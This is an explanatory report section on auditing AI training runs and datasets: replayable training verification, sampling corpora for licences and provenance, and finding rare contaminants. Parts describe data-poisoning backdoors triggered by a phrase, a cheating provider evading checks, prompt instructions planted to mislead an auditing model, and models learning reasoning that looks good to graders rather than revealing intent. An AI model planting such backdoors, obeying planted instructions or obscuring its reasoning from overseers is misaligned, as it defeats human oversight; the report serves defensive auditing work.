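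Replaying a reinforcement learning run also requires deterministic text generation. Normally, a model's answer can depend on how many other requests the chips are processing at the same time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that removes this dependence and produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model. The first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and a later one by about 34%. Its developers then extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. An auditor could in principle replay such a run, including the text the model generated for its own training, but this does not replace committing to the data in advance.

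### OVIG: a random fraction with a measured tolerance

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts that chips differ and measures by how much. It serves customers who pay a provider to adapt an existing model. The customer first publishes the task, including a hash of the dataset. The provider trains the model, keeps checkpoints at the endpoints of fixed intervals and commits to all of them. A random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay, but only after the provider has committed to the checkpoints.

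To judge an interval, the committee compares gradients instead of measuring the distance between the weights. The gradients are the lists of adjustments that the same batch of data would produce at the replayed endpoint and at the reported one. To measure how much honest runs differ, Su and colleagues ran the same training on ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD. They recorded the size of the differences at each percentile and multiplied these values by three to get the tolerance. The percentiles are more likely than a single overall distance to show a large change in a few weights.

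In the main test, the researchers altered 200 of 1,000 intervals. In each of these, the provider skipped a tenth of every batch, reused old gradients, calculated with less precision or altered the input data. OVIG detected every altered interval and rejected no honest one. For the language models, it detected changes as small as one input token, far smaller than the 5% additions in Choi and colleagues' experiments. However, OVIG only covered fine-tuning, and in its largest language-model test the provider trained about 1 billion of the model's 4 billion weights.

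Su and colleagues also simulated a provider that knew the rule and made the largest manipulation that would still pass. The provider changed 86% of the predictions it targeted when there was no check, and none under OVIG. The original proof-of-learning distance also stopped the manipulation when the auditor could check every step, but with intervals of 2,000 steps, all the manipulations succeeded against the same language model. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did not reduce the 86%, but this comparison is not entirely fair to their protocol because it left out the replay.

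The compute and storage estimates are for a million-step run that trains about 25 million weights. With 2,000-step intervals, a five-member committee that replays 5% of the run adds 14.3% to the total compute. With one-step intervals, checking the same share would raise the total to more than 16 times that of unverified training. The longer intervals also reduce storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes.

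OVIG's perfect detection rate applies only to the intervals the committee opens, 25 out of 500 in this example. The committee has a 5% chance of drawing a cheated interval if the provider cheats in only one, and about a 93% chance of drawing at least one if the provider cheats in 50. Su and colleagues deter cheating with a deposit, about $493 in this case, which the provider loses if an interval fails. A frontier developer could have much more to gain from a false declaration, so the deposit or the audited fraction would have to be much larger.

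The tolerance may also need recalibrating when the training changes. When the researchers used a tolerance calibrated on one dataset to check honest training on another, the false-alarm rate was as high as 1.1% per interval. At that rate, about a quarter of honest providers would have at least one false alarm among 25 audited intervals. The average rate over all the transfer tests was 0.055%, which would give about one honest provider in 70 a false alarm over the same number of intervals.

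### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require someone on the auditor's side to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid this. The developer would publish hashes of the dataset, the model's design and the starting weights, and then prove that a given training step used a batch from the committed dataset and correctly turned the old weights into the new ones. This would not show that the committed data is permitted, unless the developer also proved that the data had passed an agreed content filter.

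Existing systems can do this only for small pieces of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, the first system for this type of fine-tuning, can prove one step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on an A100 chip. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days. Earlier work proved complete training only for image models with tens of millions of weights. These systems also replace the chips' floating-point arithmetic with a simpler kind, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model. The paper cites Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving a training run with such methods would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the training.

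In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a system that would use proofs to check a random sample of the chips' actual arithmetic. The developer commits to the training data, model design and starting weights before training. During training, the developer's chips publish hashes of intermediate results, while devices on the network cables independently hash the traffic between servers. When the auditor selects a step, the developer repeats it and proves that the results match both sets of hashes. Without the network hashes, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place.

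The researchers estimate that these preparations would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the training deterministic. The estimate excludes generating the proofs, and nobody has yet measured the whole system on a large model. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and special verification chips to take six to ten years.

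This schedule depends on solving 13 open problems, including how to match the numbers inside the model to the traffic on the cables. The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the first two are increasingly important for frontier capabilities. A working system in 2029 might therefore still leave out much of what goes into a leading model. The authors see dense pretraining as the necessary first step because every later stage builds on it.

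### Tests on the finished model alone

An auditor without a transcript can still use membership inference to test whether the finished model trained on a particular document. In the simplest form, the auditor measures the model's loss on the document and concludes that it was in the training data if the loss is unusually low. This requires no records from the developer, so it can reveal undeclared data if the auditor already suspects which documents to test.

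How well a model predicts a single document is weak evidence of whether it was trained on that document. The model may predict the document well because the text is simple, resembles other texts or is quoted in the training data, even if the document itself was not included. A document from early in the run may also leave little trace in the final model, because the memorisation that Choi and colleagues measured fades as training continues.

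A test with seemingly low error rates can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 documents, 10 of which were in the training data. If the test flags 60% of those 10 and 5% of the other 990, it will flag 6 documents correctly and about 50 incorrectly. A flagged document then has only an 11% chance of having been in the training data. A negative result also does little to show that a document was absent, because the test would have missed 4 of the 10 that were present.

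Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. Jia and colleagues mention it as a way to recognise a stolen model from its owner's training data. It can work where membership inference fails because it combines weak evidence from many documents, which is also why Choi and colleagues pool many items per segment. If 56% of a collection's documents score above the median for unseen text, one high score is almost no evidence, but 560 high scores out of 1,000 are strong evidence that something distinguishes the collection from the unseen text. To conclude that the difference comes from training, the auditor needs unseen documents of the same type, period and style. For a newspaper, these might be unpublished articles from the same years. If the comparison documents are newer, the model may predict them less well simply because they describe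 events after its training.

Ordinary benchmarks are even less informative about how a developer trained a model. Su and colleagues manipulated training to change a model's answers to 10 chosen examples. All 10 changes succeeded, but the language model's accuracy rose by 0.024 percentage points and an image model's fell by 0.08, differences too small to notice in a normal evaluation.

A strong result from dataset inference can still justify a closer look at the training records. The developer could respond with a transcript that does not contain the suspected data, and the auditor would then have to check whether it is genuine. A replay can show that the recorded steps lead to the recorded weights, but Choi and colleagues do not claim that their protocol is provably secure. They tested it against known forgeries and a few new ones, and warn that a combination of forgeries might defeat defences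 that stop each one alone.

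## Sampling a training corpus to estimate where its data came from

A corpus that passes these tests is still far too large to read. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, and reading each for one minute would take more than 7,000 years. A random sample of a few thousand documents can show how much of the training used licensed text, code or the output of other models, if the auditor counts the right units.

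### Documents, tokens and repeats

The figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3 show how much a source's share depends on the unit:

| Source | Share of documents collected | Share of tokens collected | Share of tokens in the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 97.0% | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
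| arXiv papers | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Academic PDFs make up 1% of the documents but 10% of the tokens, because the average PDF has about 9,600 tokens and the average web page about 840. Repetition also changes the shares. The institute used each mathematical page about four and a half times and the best ordinary web pages up to seven times, while leaving out many others. In midtraining, short quiz questions that a model had written from Reddit posts made up 43% of the documents but only 6% of the tokens.

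The share of tokens from each source describes the training best, because the model learns from every token it processes. But a single token has no author or licence, so the auditor has to judge the document it belongs to. For questions of permission, the website is often a better unit, since one owner usually sets the terms for the whole site. Most paperwork refers to datasets, because developers buy, license and download them whole. In reinforcement learning, the natural unit is the task, together with the model's attempts at it.

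The parties also have to agree on the categories. Olmo 3's mathematical pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and counting them as web data raises the web's share of the mix from 76% to 79%.

### How often the model trained on each source

Repetition can reverse the ranking of the sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text and the final phase of training a model on it. In that phase, 12 gigabytes of books, used twice, supplied 16% of the data. A collection of academic papers 15 times as large supplied only 12%, because the developers used a tenth of it.

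Planned proportions are not reliable evidence either. *NeoMME* (2026) lists weights for 58 text datasets but explains that these are settings for the sampling software, not observed shares of tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists some sources with zero epochs (passes through the data), meaning the developers considered them but did not train on them.

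Two models can also be trained on different amounts of the same corpus. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the smaller OLMo 2 models were trained on one pass through their pretraining mix and the largest on one and a half. Training of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model stopped with about 7% of its mix unused. The proportions of a mix can also change during a run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that filtered and synthetic web pages made up 49% of tokens in the first three quarters of the Nvidia model's pretraining and 38% in the last quarter. An auditor who sampled only one phase would get the wrong share for the whole run.

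The best evidence of exposure is a record of the data order. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues save how many documents the run has used from each source and how many times it has gone through that source. An auditor can use these counts to work out how much of each source the model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

### Designing the sample

With such a record, the auditor can pick token positions at random from the whole training stream, across every stage, and examine the documents found there. A document that is twice as long, or that the developer used twice as often, has twice the chance of selection, so a source's share of the sample estimates its share of the training tokens without weighting. If the auditor instead drew 1,000 of Olmo 3's collected documents with equal chances, only about ten would be PDFs, and those ten would have to represent a tenth of all the tokens.

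The auditor can divide the frame into strata by source to ensure that the sample includes enough of each. A proportional sample of 2,000 documents from the Olmo 3 mix would contain about 1,520 web pages, 17 arXiv papers and perhaps one encyclopedia article. The auditor can draw more from small or varied strata and weight each result by the stratum's share of training tokens. Many developers already divide their data more finely. Olmo 3's web text, for example, has 480 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality levels.

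Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of the training tokens has an open licence. The token shares in this example come from Olmo 3, but the sample results are invented.

| Stratum | Share of tokens (W) | Documents sampled (n) | Share openly licensed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 1,200 | 5% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 400 | 30% |
| Code | 6.9% | 200 | 90% |
| Other | 3.4% | 200 | 20% |

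The estimate is the sum of W × p, or 14.8%. For a simple random sample, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to another, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 2,000 documents and a share of 14.8%, this gives 0.79 percentage points. For the stratified sample, the auditor adds up the errors of the strata:

SE = √(sum of W² × p(1 − p) / n) ≈ 0.60 percentage points

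Both formulas assume that the documents are independent. To save work, an auditor might instead pick websites, publishers or code repositories first and then take ten documents from each. Documents from one place tend to have the same licence, so the second adds less information than the first. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

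Here m is the number of documents per group, and ρ measures how alike the documents in a group are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical answers. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The standard error rises by a factor of √3.7 to 1.15 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 12.5% to 17.0%. The 2,000 documents give about as much precision as 540 independent ones. If all the documents on a site share one licence, ρ is close to 1 and the auditor should take one document from each of many sites.

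Near-duplicates form such groups too, and they also obscure where a text came from. Removing duplicates reduced Olmo 3's web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Among near-identical pages, the institute kept the one crawled most recently. The surviving copy of a news article may therefore carry the address of a site that reposted it, so the auditor should also ask for the addresses of the deleted copies.

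Two people should label each document without seeing each other's answers, and a third should settle disagreements. High agreement can be misleading, because two labellers who each called a random 10% of documents licensed would still agree 82% of the time. Labelling errors matter most when the true licensed share is small. If the labellers wrongly accept 2% of unlicensed documents, a corpus with no licensed text will appear to be 2% licensed, however large the sample. The auditor should estimate this error on documents with known licences and report it with the sampling error.

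### The CommonPool audit

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much personal information was in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images collected from the web for training image models. They downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items, and used software to flag possible names, identity numbers and other personal details in the text inside the images. The software often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, including some that belonged to children.

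To estimate the number of résumés, the researchers started with 3,770 items that matched keywords such as "curriculum vitae". They could download 3,634 of these images, and 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. For 168 of them, they found a public profile or news article about a person of the same name that matched the document on at least three details. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, this suggests about 168,000 such images in the full dataset, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They widened the interval because they were making several estimates at once.

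They also tested CommonPool's privacy protection. By default, its download software blurs the faces that a detection program found when the creators built the dataset. The researchers ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, it detected a face where the first had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives an estimated 100 to 119 million images with faces that the software leaves unblurred, although most of those faces are small.

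These intervals account only for sampling error. The text-reading software found 68% of the words in a test on 100 images, and the manual work focused on English, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds. They also counted images rather than people, and some résumés appeared on more than one hosting site. CommonPool consists of links to images, and 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, so the audit examined what was left in April 2025 of a dataset from 2023. An auditor with access to the developer's stored copy would avoid this problem and could also find out how often a model trained on each image, which a public dataset cannot show.

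### Evidence of where a document came from

The main record for web pages is the crawl log, which should give each page's address, the date it was crawled and the site's instructions to crawlers on that day. Ettinger and colleagues report that their PDF crawler identified itself, followed those instructions and did not bypass paywalls. An auditor could compare a few entries in the crawl log with the websites' server logs. The date matters because many sites have restricted AI crawlers only since 2023, whereas CommonPool's links come from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Public archives can only partly replace a missing log. Hong and colleagues found archive records for 70 of the 168 résumé images.

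For purchased data, the auditor can compare the contract with the invoice and the list of delivered files, and check that the contract permits training. The developer's documentation may not be detailed enough to trace a particular file. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, of which around 5 billion came from curated or purchased technical material and 10 billion from a company's internal data. But the documentation does not give the number of documents in the technical material or its overlap with other sources, so the auditor would need the seller's delivery records.

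Licence labels are particularly unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the licences and sources of 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,015 datasets with permissive licence labels on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. Only 3.5% included the full licence text, and 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. A label without the licence text may still be correct, but the auditor has to confirm it from another source.

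Restrictions can also disappear as material passes from one developer to another. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Tracing such chains from public information is often impossible, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in their metadata (*Don't Trust the Label*, 2026). An auditor should go back to the original publisher for at least some of the sampled documents, because two labellers who both rely on the hosting site's label will agree even when it is wrong.

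### Searching the whole corpus

For some open models, anyone can search all the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the 3.2 billion documents behind one of the OLMo 2 models. Such a search has no sampling error, so it is a good way to check whether a named book or website is present, but it misses paraphrases and translations, and even small differences in spelling matter. To count short phrases in two corpora, *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) needed separate searches for capital and lower-case letters and for straight and curly apostrophes. One corpus was a stand-in for the mix that OLMo 2 was trained on, so the counts for that model are approximate.

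The number of matches does not show how often the model trained on a text. The tool leaves midtraining sources out of its index if they already appear in the pretraining data, and the largest OLMo 2 model trained on part of its pretraining mix twice. Token totals can also differ. *OLMoTrace* gives 4.6 trillion tokens for a mix that *OLMo-Detect* puts at 4 trillion, probably because words were split differently in the two counts. An auditor should recount every source with the audited model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens).

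### Data without a fixed list

Reinforcement learning creates much of its data during the run, so the developer has to build the sampling frame as the run proceeds, by numbering every attempt and handing over a hash of each batch. At the end of each day, a public random number would select the attempts that the developer has to keep in full. The frame should include discarded attempts, because the choice of which to discard also shapes the model. *IndustryLLM* distinguishes between the examples a model generated, the unique ones the developers kept and the amount of training on each, but acknowledges that its records do not separate the three. Attempts at the same task resemble one another, so the auditor should sample many tasks and only a few attempts at each.

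About 58% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining came from sources that the Allen Institute for AI classifies as synthetic. One source consists of mathematical web pages rewritten by Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The institute created it because an existing version, rewritten with Meta's Llama models, had licence restrictions. The record for a rewritten page should name the original page, the model that rewrote it and the terms of both. Broad categories hide this information. The web category in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, combines filtered pages with synthetic ones, so its total does not show how much of the text a model wrote. Ordinary web pages from recent years may also contain machine-written text that no record identifies.

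Collections of user conversations change as people add and delete chats, so the auditor needs a snapshot from a fixed date and a clear rule for what it includes. In the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, one court order, available as Midpage's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, required two simple random samples of ChatGPT logs from a single month in 2025, covering only US users of three consumer versions. A later sample of 20 million conversations spans December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that this sample excludes business, education and API customers. An estimated share of 10% from a sample this large has a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points, but excluding those customers could change the estimate by far more.

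The period the logs cover also matters. In March 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). All these logs show what ChatGPT answered, but not whether OpenAI trained on the conversations. An auditor would have to match them with the training records to establish that.

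### Sampling confidential data without taking copies

The simplest arrangement is a reading room. In a lawsuit by several authors, OpenAI agreed to let their lawyers view its training data on an offline computer at its headquarters. Futurism reports that they could take notes but not copy the data. For a similar inspection at Microsoft, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) specifies a secured laptop with tools for viewing and searching. An auditor could work the same way, checking each sampled document against its hash and leaving with only the labels. The auditor should also control the selection and the search. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) explains that the judge in the ChatGPT case refused to let OpenAI search the 20 million conversations itself and use the results to choose what to hand over.

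At five minutes per document, two labellers would each need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to read a sample of 2,000 documents.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even its operator cannot look into, would allow software to do most of this work. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how an enclave signs a hash of its software, so that both sides can check the hash before releasing any data. Both sides also need to be able to rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash, because otherwise they know only that the software hasn't been changed, not what it does. Inside the enclave, the auditor's program could draw the sample, label the documents and release only the totals. The developer would have to limit how detailed these totals are, because a total for a single document reveals its label.

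*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes using an AI model inside such hardware to examine confidential files. The developer must commit to the dataset before the audit, but could already have planted instructions in the files to mislead the model. A person should therefore read some of the same documents in the reading room, which also gives an estimate of the software's labelling errors.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust an enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and later proves that its answers to the auditor's questions match the committed data. The proof of training is still impractical for frontier models, and a proven answer about licences is only as accurate as the licence labels in the dataset.

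## Searching for rare contaminants

A sample of 2,000 documents can show that about a tenth of a corpus comes from academic papers, but it will almost certainly miss a few hundred contaminated documents among billions. A contaminant is material that a rule prohibits or that the developer says is absent, and for some contaminants a few hundred documents are enough to matter. How an auditor should search for a contaminant depends on why it matters.

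### Kinds of contaminant

Some material is illegal to possess, whatever a model learns from it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion image-text pairs (Fortune, 2023) used to train image generators. Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined over 32 million entries, or about 0.6% of the total (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023). They found more than 3,000 suspected instances (404 Media, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2024) and could confirm about a third. Since they checked only a subset, the full dataset probably contained thousands more (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).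 A cleaned version came back online in 2024 with thousands of links removed, but existing copies and models were unaffected.

Pirated works expose a developer to claims for damages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had kept copies after deciding not to train on them any more. An auditor who searched only the final training mix could miss such a collection, so checking a claim that a developer holds no pirated works requires searching its storage as well.

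Hazardous technical knowledge often comes from lawful material, such as virology papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on web pages and scientific text. The model trained on unfiltered data correctly answered 43% of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, where guessing would give 25%. A model answered 35% correctly when trained without the documents flagged by their strictest filter.

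Benchmark questions and answers inflate test scores when they appear in the training data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had entered GPT-4's training data by mistake, and it left the benchmark out of its published results.

A training error can contaminate a run even if every document is acceptable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers may want to hide this reasoning from the grader in reinforcement learning, because the model may otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is about to do. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that graders had seen this reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected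 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6 had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes.

### How few documents can poison a model

Poison is material that somebody plants so that a model learns a hidden behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poison an attacker would need. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, gave models a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise.

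The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and repeated every combination three times, making 72 models.

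The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and for which they made up only 0.00016% of training tokens. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

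Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would make attacks harder as corpora grow. If an attacker instead needs a roughly constant number of documents, a larger corpus offers more places to plant them and makes them harder for an auditor to find.

However, these models were far smaller than frontier models, and the behaviours were simple. The researchers added a second backdoor to an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, which made it switch from English to German. More complex behaviours might require more documents. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do after pretraining. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

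### Finding 250 documents among 15 billion

Suppose that 250 documents would also be enough to poison a model trained on 15 billion documents. This is an extrapolation, because at 1,000 tokens per document such a corpus would be nearly 60 times as large as the largest in the study. One document in 60 million would be poisoned, so by the 3/p rule an auditor would need about 180 million random draws for a 95% chance of including at least one.

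Software would have to read the sampled documents. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would raise about 180,000 false alarms on this sample, which would contain only three poisoned documents on average. At five minutes each, checking the alarms would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

The table compares this search with three others that use the same classifier. In the last two, the auditor correctly suspects that all the poison is in a particular 1% of the corpus, such as pages that anyone can edit.

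| Search | Documents classified | Poisoned documents among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corpus | 180 million | 3 on average | 180,000 |
| The whole corpus | 15 billion | 250 | 15 million |
| Random sample of the suspected 1% | 1.8 million | 3 on average | 1,800 |
| All of the suspected 1% | 150 million | 250 | 150,000 |

These figures assume that the classifier recognises every poisoned document. Screening the whole corpus removes the risk that a sample misses the poisoned documents, but it does not make an alarm more reliable. In both of the first two searches, only about one alarm in 60,000 is real.

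Risk-based sampling can reduce the work a hundredfold if the auditor's suspicion is right. If only half of the poison is in the suspected part, the auditor needs twice as many draws there, and if none of it is, no number of draws there will find it. A covert adversary, or an outside attacker who knows the auditor's risk criteria, will try to keep the poison out of the suspected part. The auditor should therefore also draw some random samples from the rest of the data, although these can detect only contaminants that are much more common than the poison in this example.

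Random sampling works much better for reinforcement learning errors that affect many episodes. Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have revealed the 8% error, if the inspector knew the reasoning should not be there. By the detection formula, 99.98% of such audits would include at least one affected episode. If the earlier error had affected exactly 0.01% of episodes, a sample of 100 would have included one only 1% of the time, and the auditor would have needed about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. The episodes with the earlier error were concentrated near the end of training, where they may have had more influence on the finished model. Redwood Research suggests focusing some auditing on such influential parts of a run.

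### How often filters miss or raise false alarms

Developers already screen whole corpora to keep hazardous knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on sensitive biology. They then searched 410 million web documents for these terms, and 91.6% passed because they contained fewer than two. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. The weaker version sent flagged documents from the last training stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

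In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six classification methods at Anthropic for finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered both whole documents and individual tokens.

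The studies report some of their results as F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of target documents that the filter flags) and precision (the share of flagged documents that are targets):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Filter | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, list of terms | Biology papers and other labelled texts | Recall 98%, precision 58% |
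| O'Brien and colleagues, list of terms | The same, with web pages added | Recall 98%, precision 44% |
| Chen and colleagues, large model with instructions | Machine-written documents | F1 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues, small fine-tuned model | Machine-written documents | F1 0.94 |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | Educational web pages | F1 0.94 |
| Rathi and Radford, single tokens | Educational web pages | F1 0.89 |

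An auditor cannot determine how much a filter misses from its F1 score alone. A score of 0.94 could mean that recall and precision are both 94%, or that the filter flags 89% of the target documents and no other documents.

Precision also depends on how common the target is in the test set. More than a third of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' larger test set were targets, probably a far higher share than in the web corpus. If one web document in 1,000 were a target, only about 1.2% of the documents flagged by the list of terms would be targets. At that rate, the list would wrongly flag about 34 million documents in the pretraining data.

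This false alarm rate may be acceptable to a developer, who loses some useful text and can replace it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text so that they would miss fewer targets, and found little or no loss of general ability. But the rate is too high for an auditor who has to investigate every alarm. It is more practical to verify that the developer ran the filter, and then sample the documents that passed. If 3,000 random documents from this group contain no targets, the auditor can be 95% confident that targets make up less than 0.1% of the group. In this corpus, that could still be about 375,000 documents.

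A classifier that scores well in tests may not filter real data well. Chen and colleagues' best-scoring classifier needed too much compute to run on the entire corpus, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier. Filtering with both slightly raised the trained model's score on the harmful-knowledge test instead of lowering it. The smaller classifier alone reduced the model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers suggest that real documents may have differed too much from the machine-written ones in the classifier test.

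An auditor should measure a filter's errors on real documents from the corpus. To measure misses, the auditor could insert harmless marked documents that resemble the target and count how many the filter catches. These should include different formats, because a filter may recognise information in a scientific paper but miss it in an exam question. O'Brien and colleagues had labelled examples that were almost all scientific papers, so they used a language model to rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to train their classifier.

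The auditor also needs test documents that the developer's classifier did not select. *DETER* (2026), a study of models trained to resist later tampering, acknowledges that the same classifier filtered its training data and defined some of its test sets. If such a classifier misses a whole subfield, both the training data and the test will appear clean.

The size of the inspected unit also matters, because an auditor who labels each document by its main topic could overlook much of what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short passages in otherwise English documents. A document filter must either keep such passages or discard the harmless text around them. In Rathi and Radford's largest experiment, filtering whole documents reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute about 30-fold, while removing individual tokens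 was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold.

Screening uses far fewer FLOP than training. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive pipeline used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. But a complete filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours that training took. The share of chip-hours was higher perhaps because the chips ran far below their peak speed during filtering or waited for work done on CPUs. An auditor who books time on the developer's cluster should plan using the chip-hour figure.

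Later training stages can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining corpus. In *DETER*, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of new medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues, however, found that their filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text. The studies differ in their models, subjects and measures, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The *DETER* result is still a good reason to screen fine-tuning data as carefully as the pretraining corpus, especially since fine-tuning datasets are much smaller.

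### Matching known material

If the auditor has a copy of the contaminant, searching the data for matches produces far fewer false alarms than using a classifier. An exact search for a long sentence from a novel will rarely flag an unrelated document, but it will miss copies in which that sentence differs slightly.

Fuzzy matching allows for such changes. One common method splits each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and measures how many sequences two texts share:

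similarity = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

A test question of 100 words contains 96 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle changes five of them. The two versions then share 91 of their 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 90%, although an exact search for the whole question would not find the altered copy. When a short question is part of a long web page, the page's other text lowers this score, so the auditor should instead calculate the share of the question's sequences that appear on the page. A translation may share no sequences with the original. Lowering the required similarity catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated texts that quote the same source.

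Investigators search for illegal images by comparing perceptual hashes of the images in a dataset with those of known abuse images. Unlike the hashes used for commitments, perceptual hashes stay similar when an image is resized or compressed. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, most US institutions are not legally allowed to view such images, even to verify a match. The auditor therefore cannot have two people label a sample, as for licences, and needs an authorised organisation to confirm any matches. Hash matching also cannot find images that nobody has reported before.

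Matching works for pirated books if the auditor can obtain the catalogue and files of a known pirate library. But a match shows only that the developer has the text. The developer may have bought the book, so the auditor still needs the download log or purchase record.

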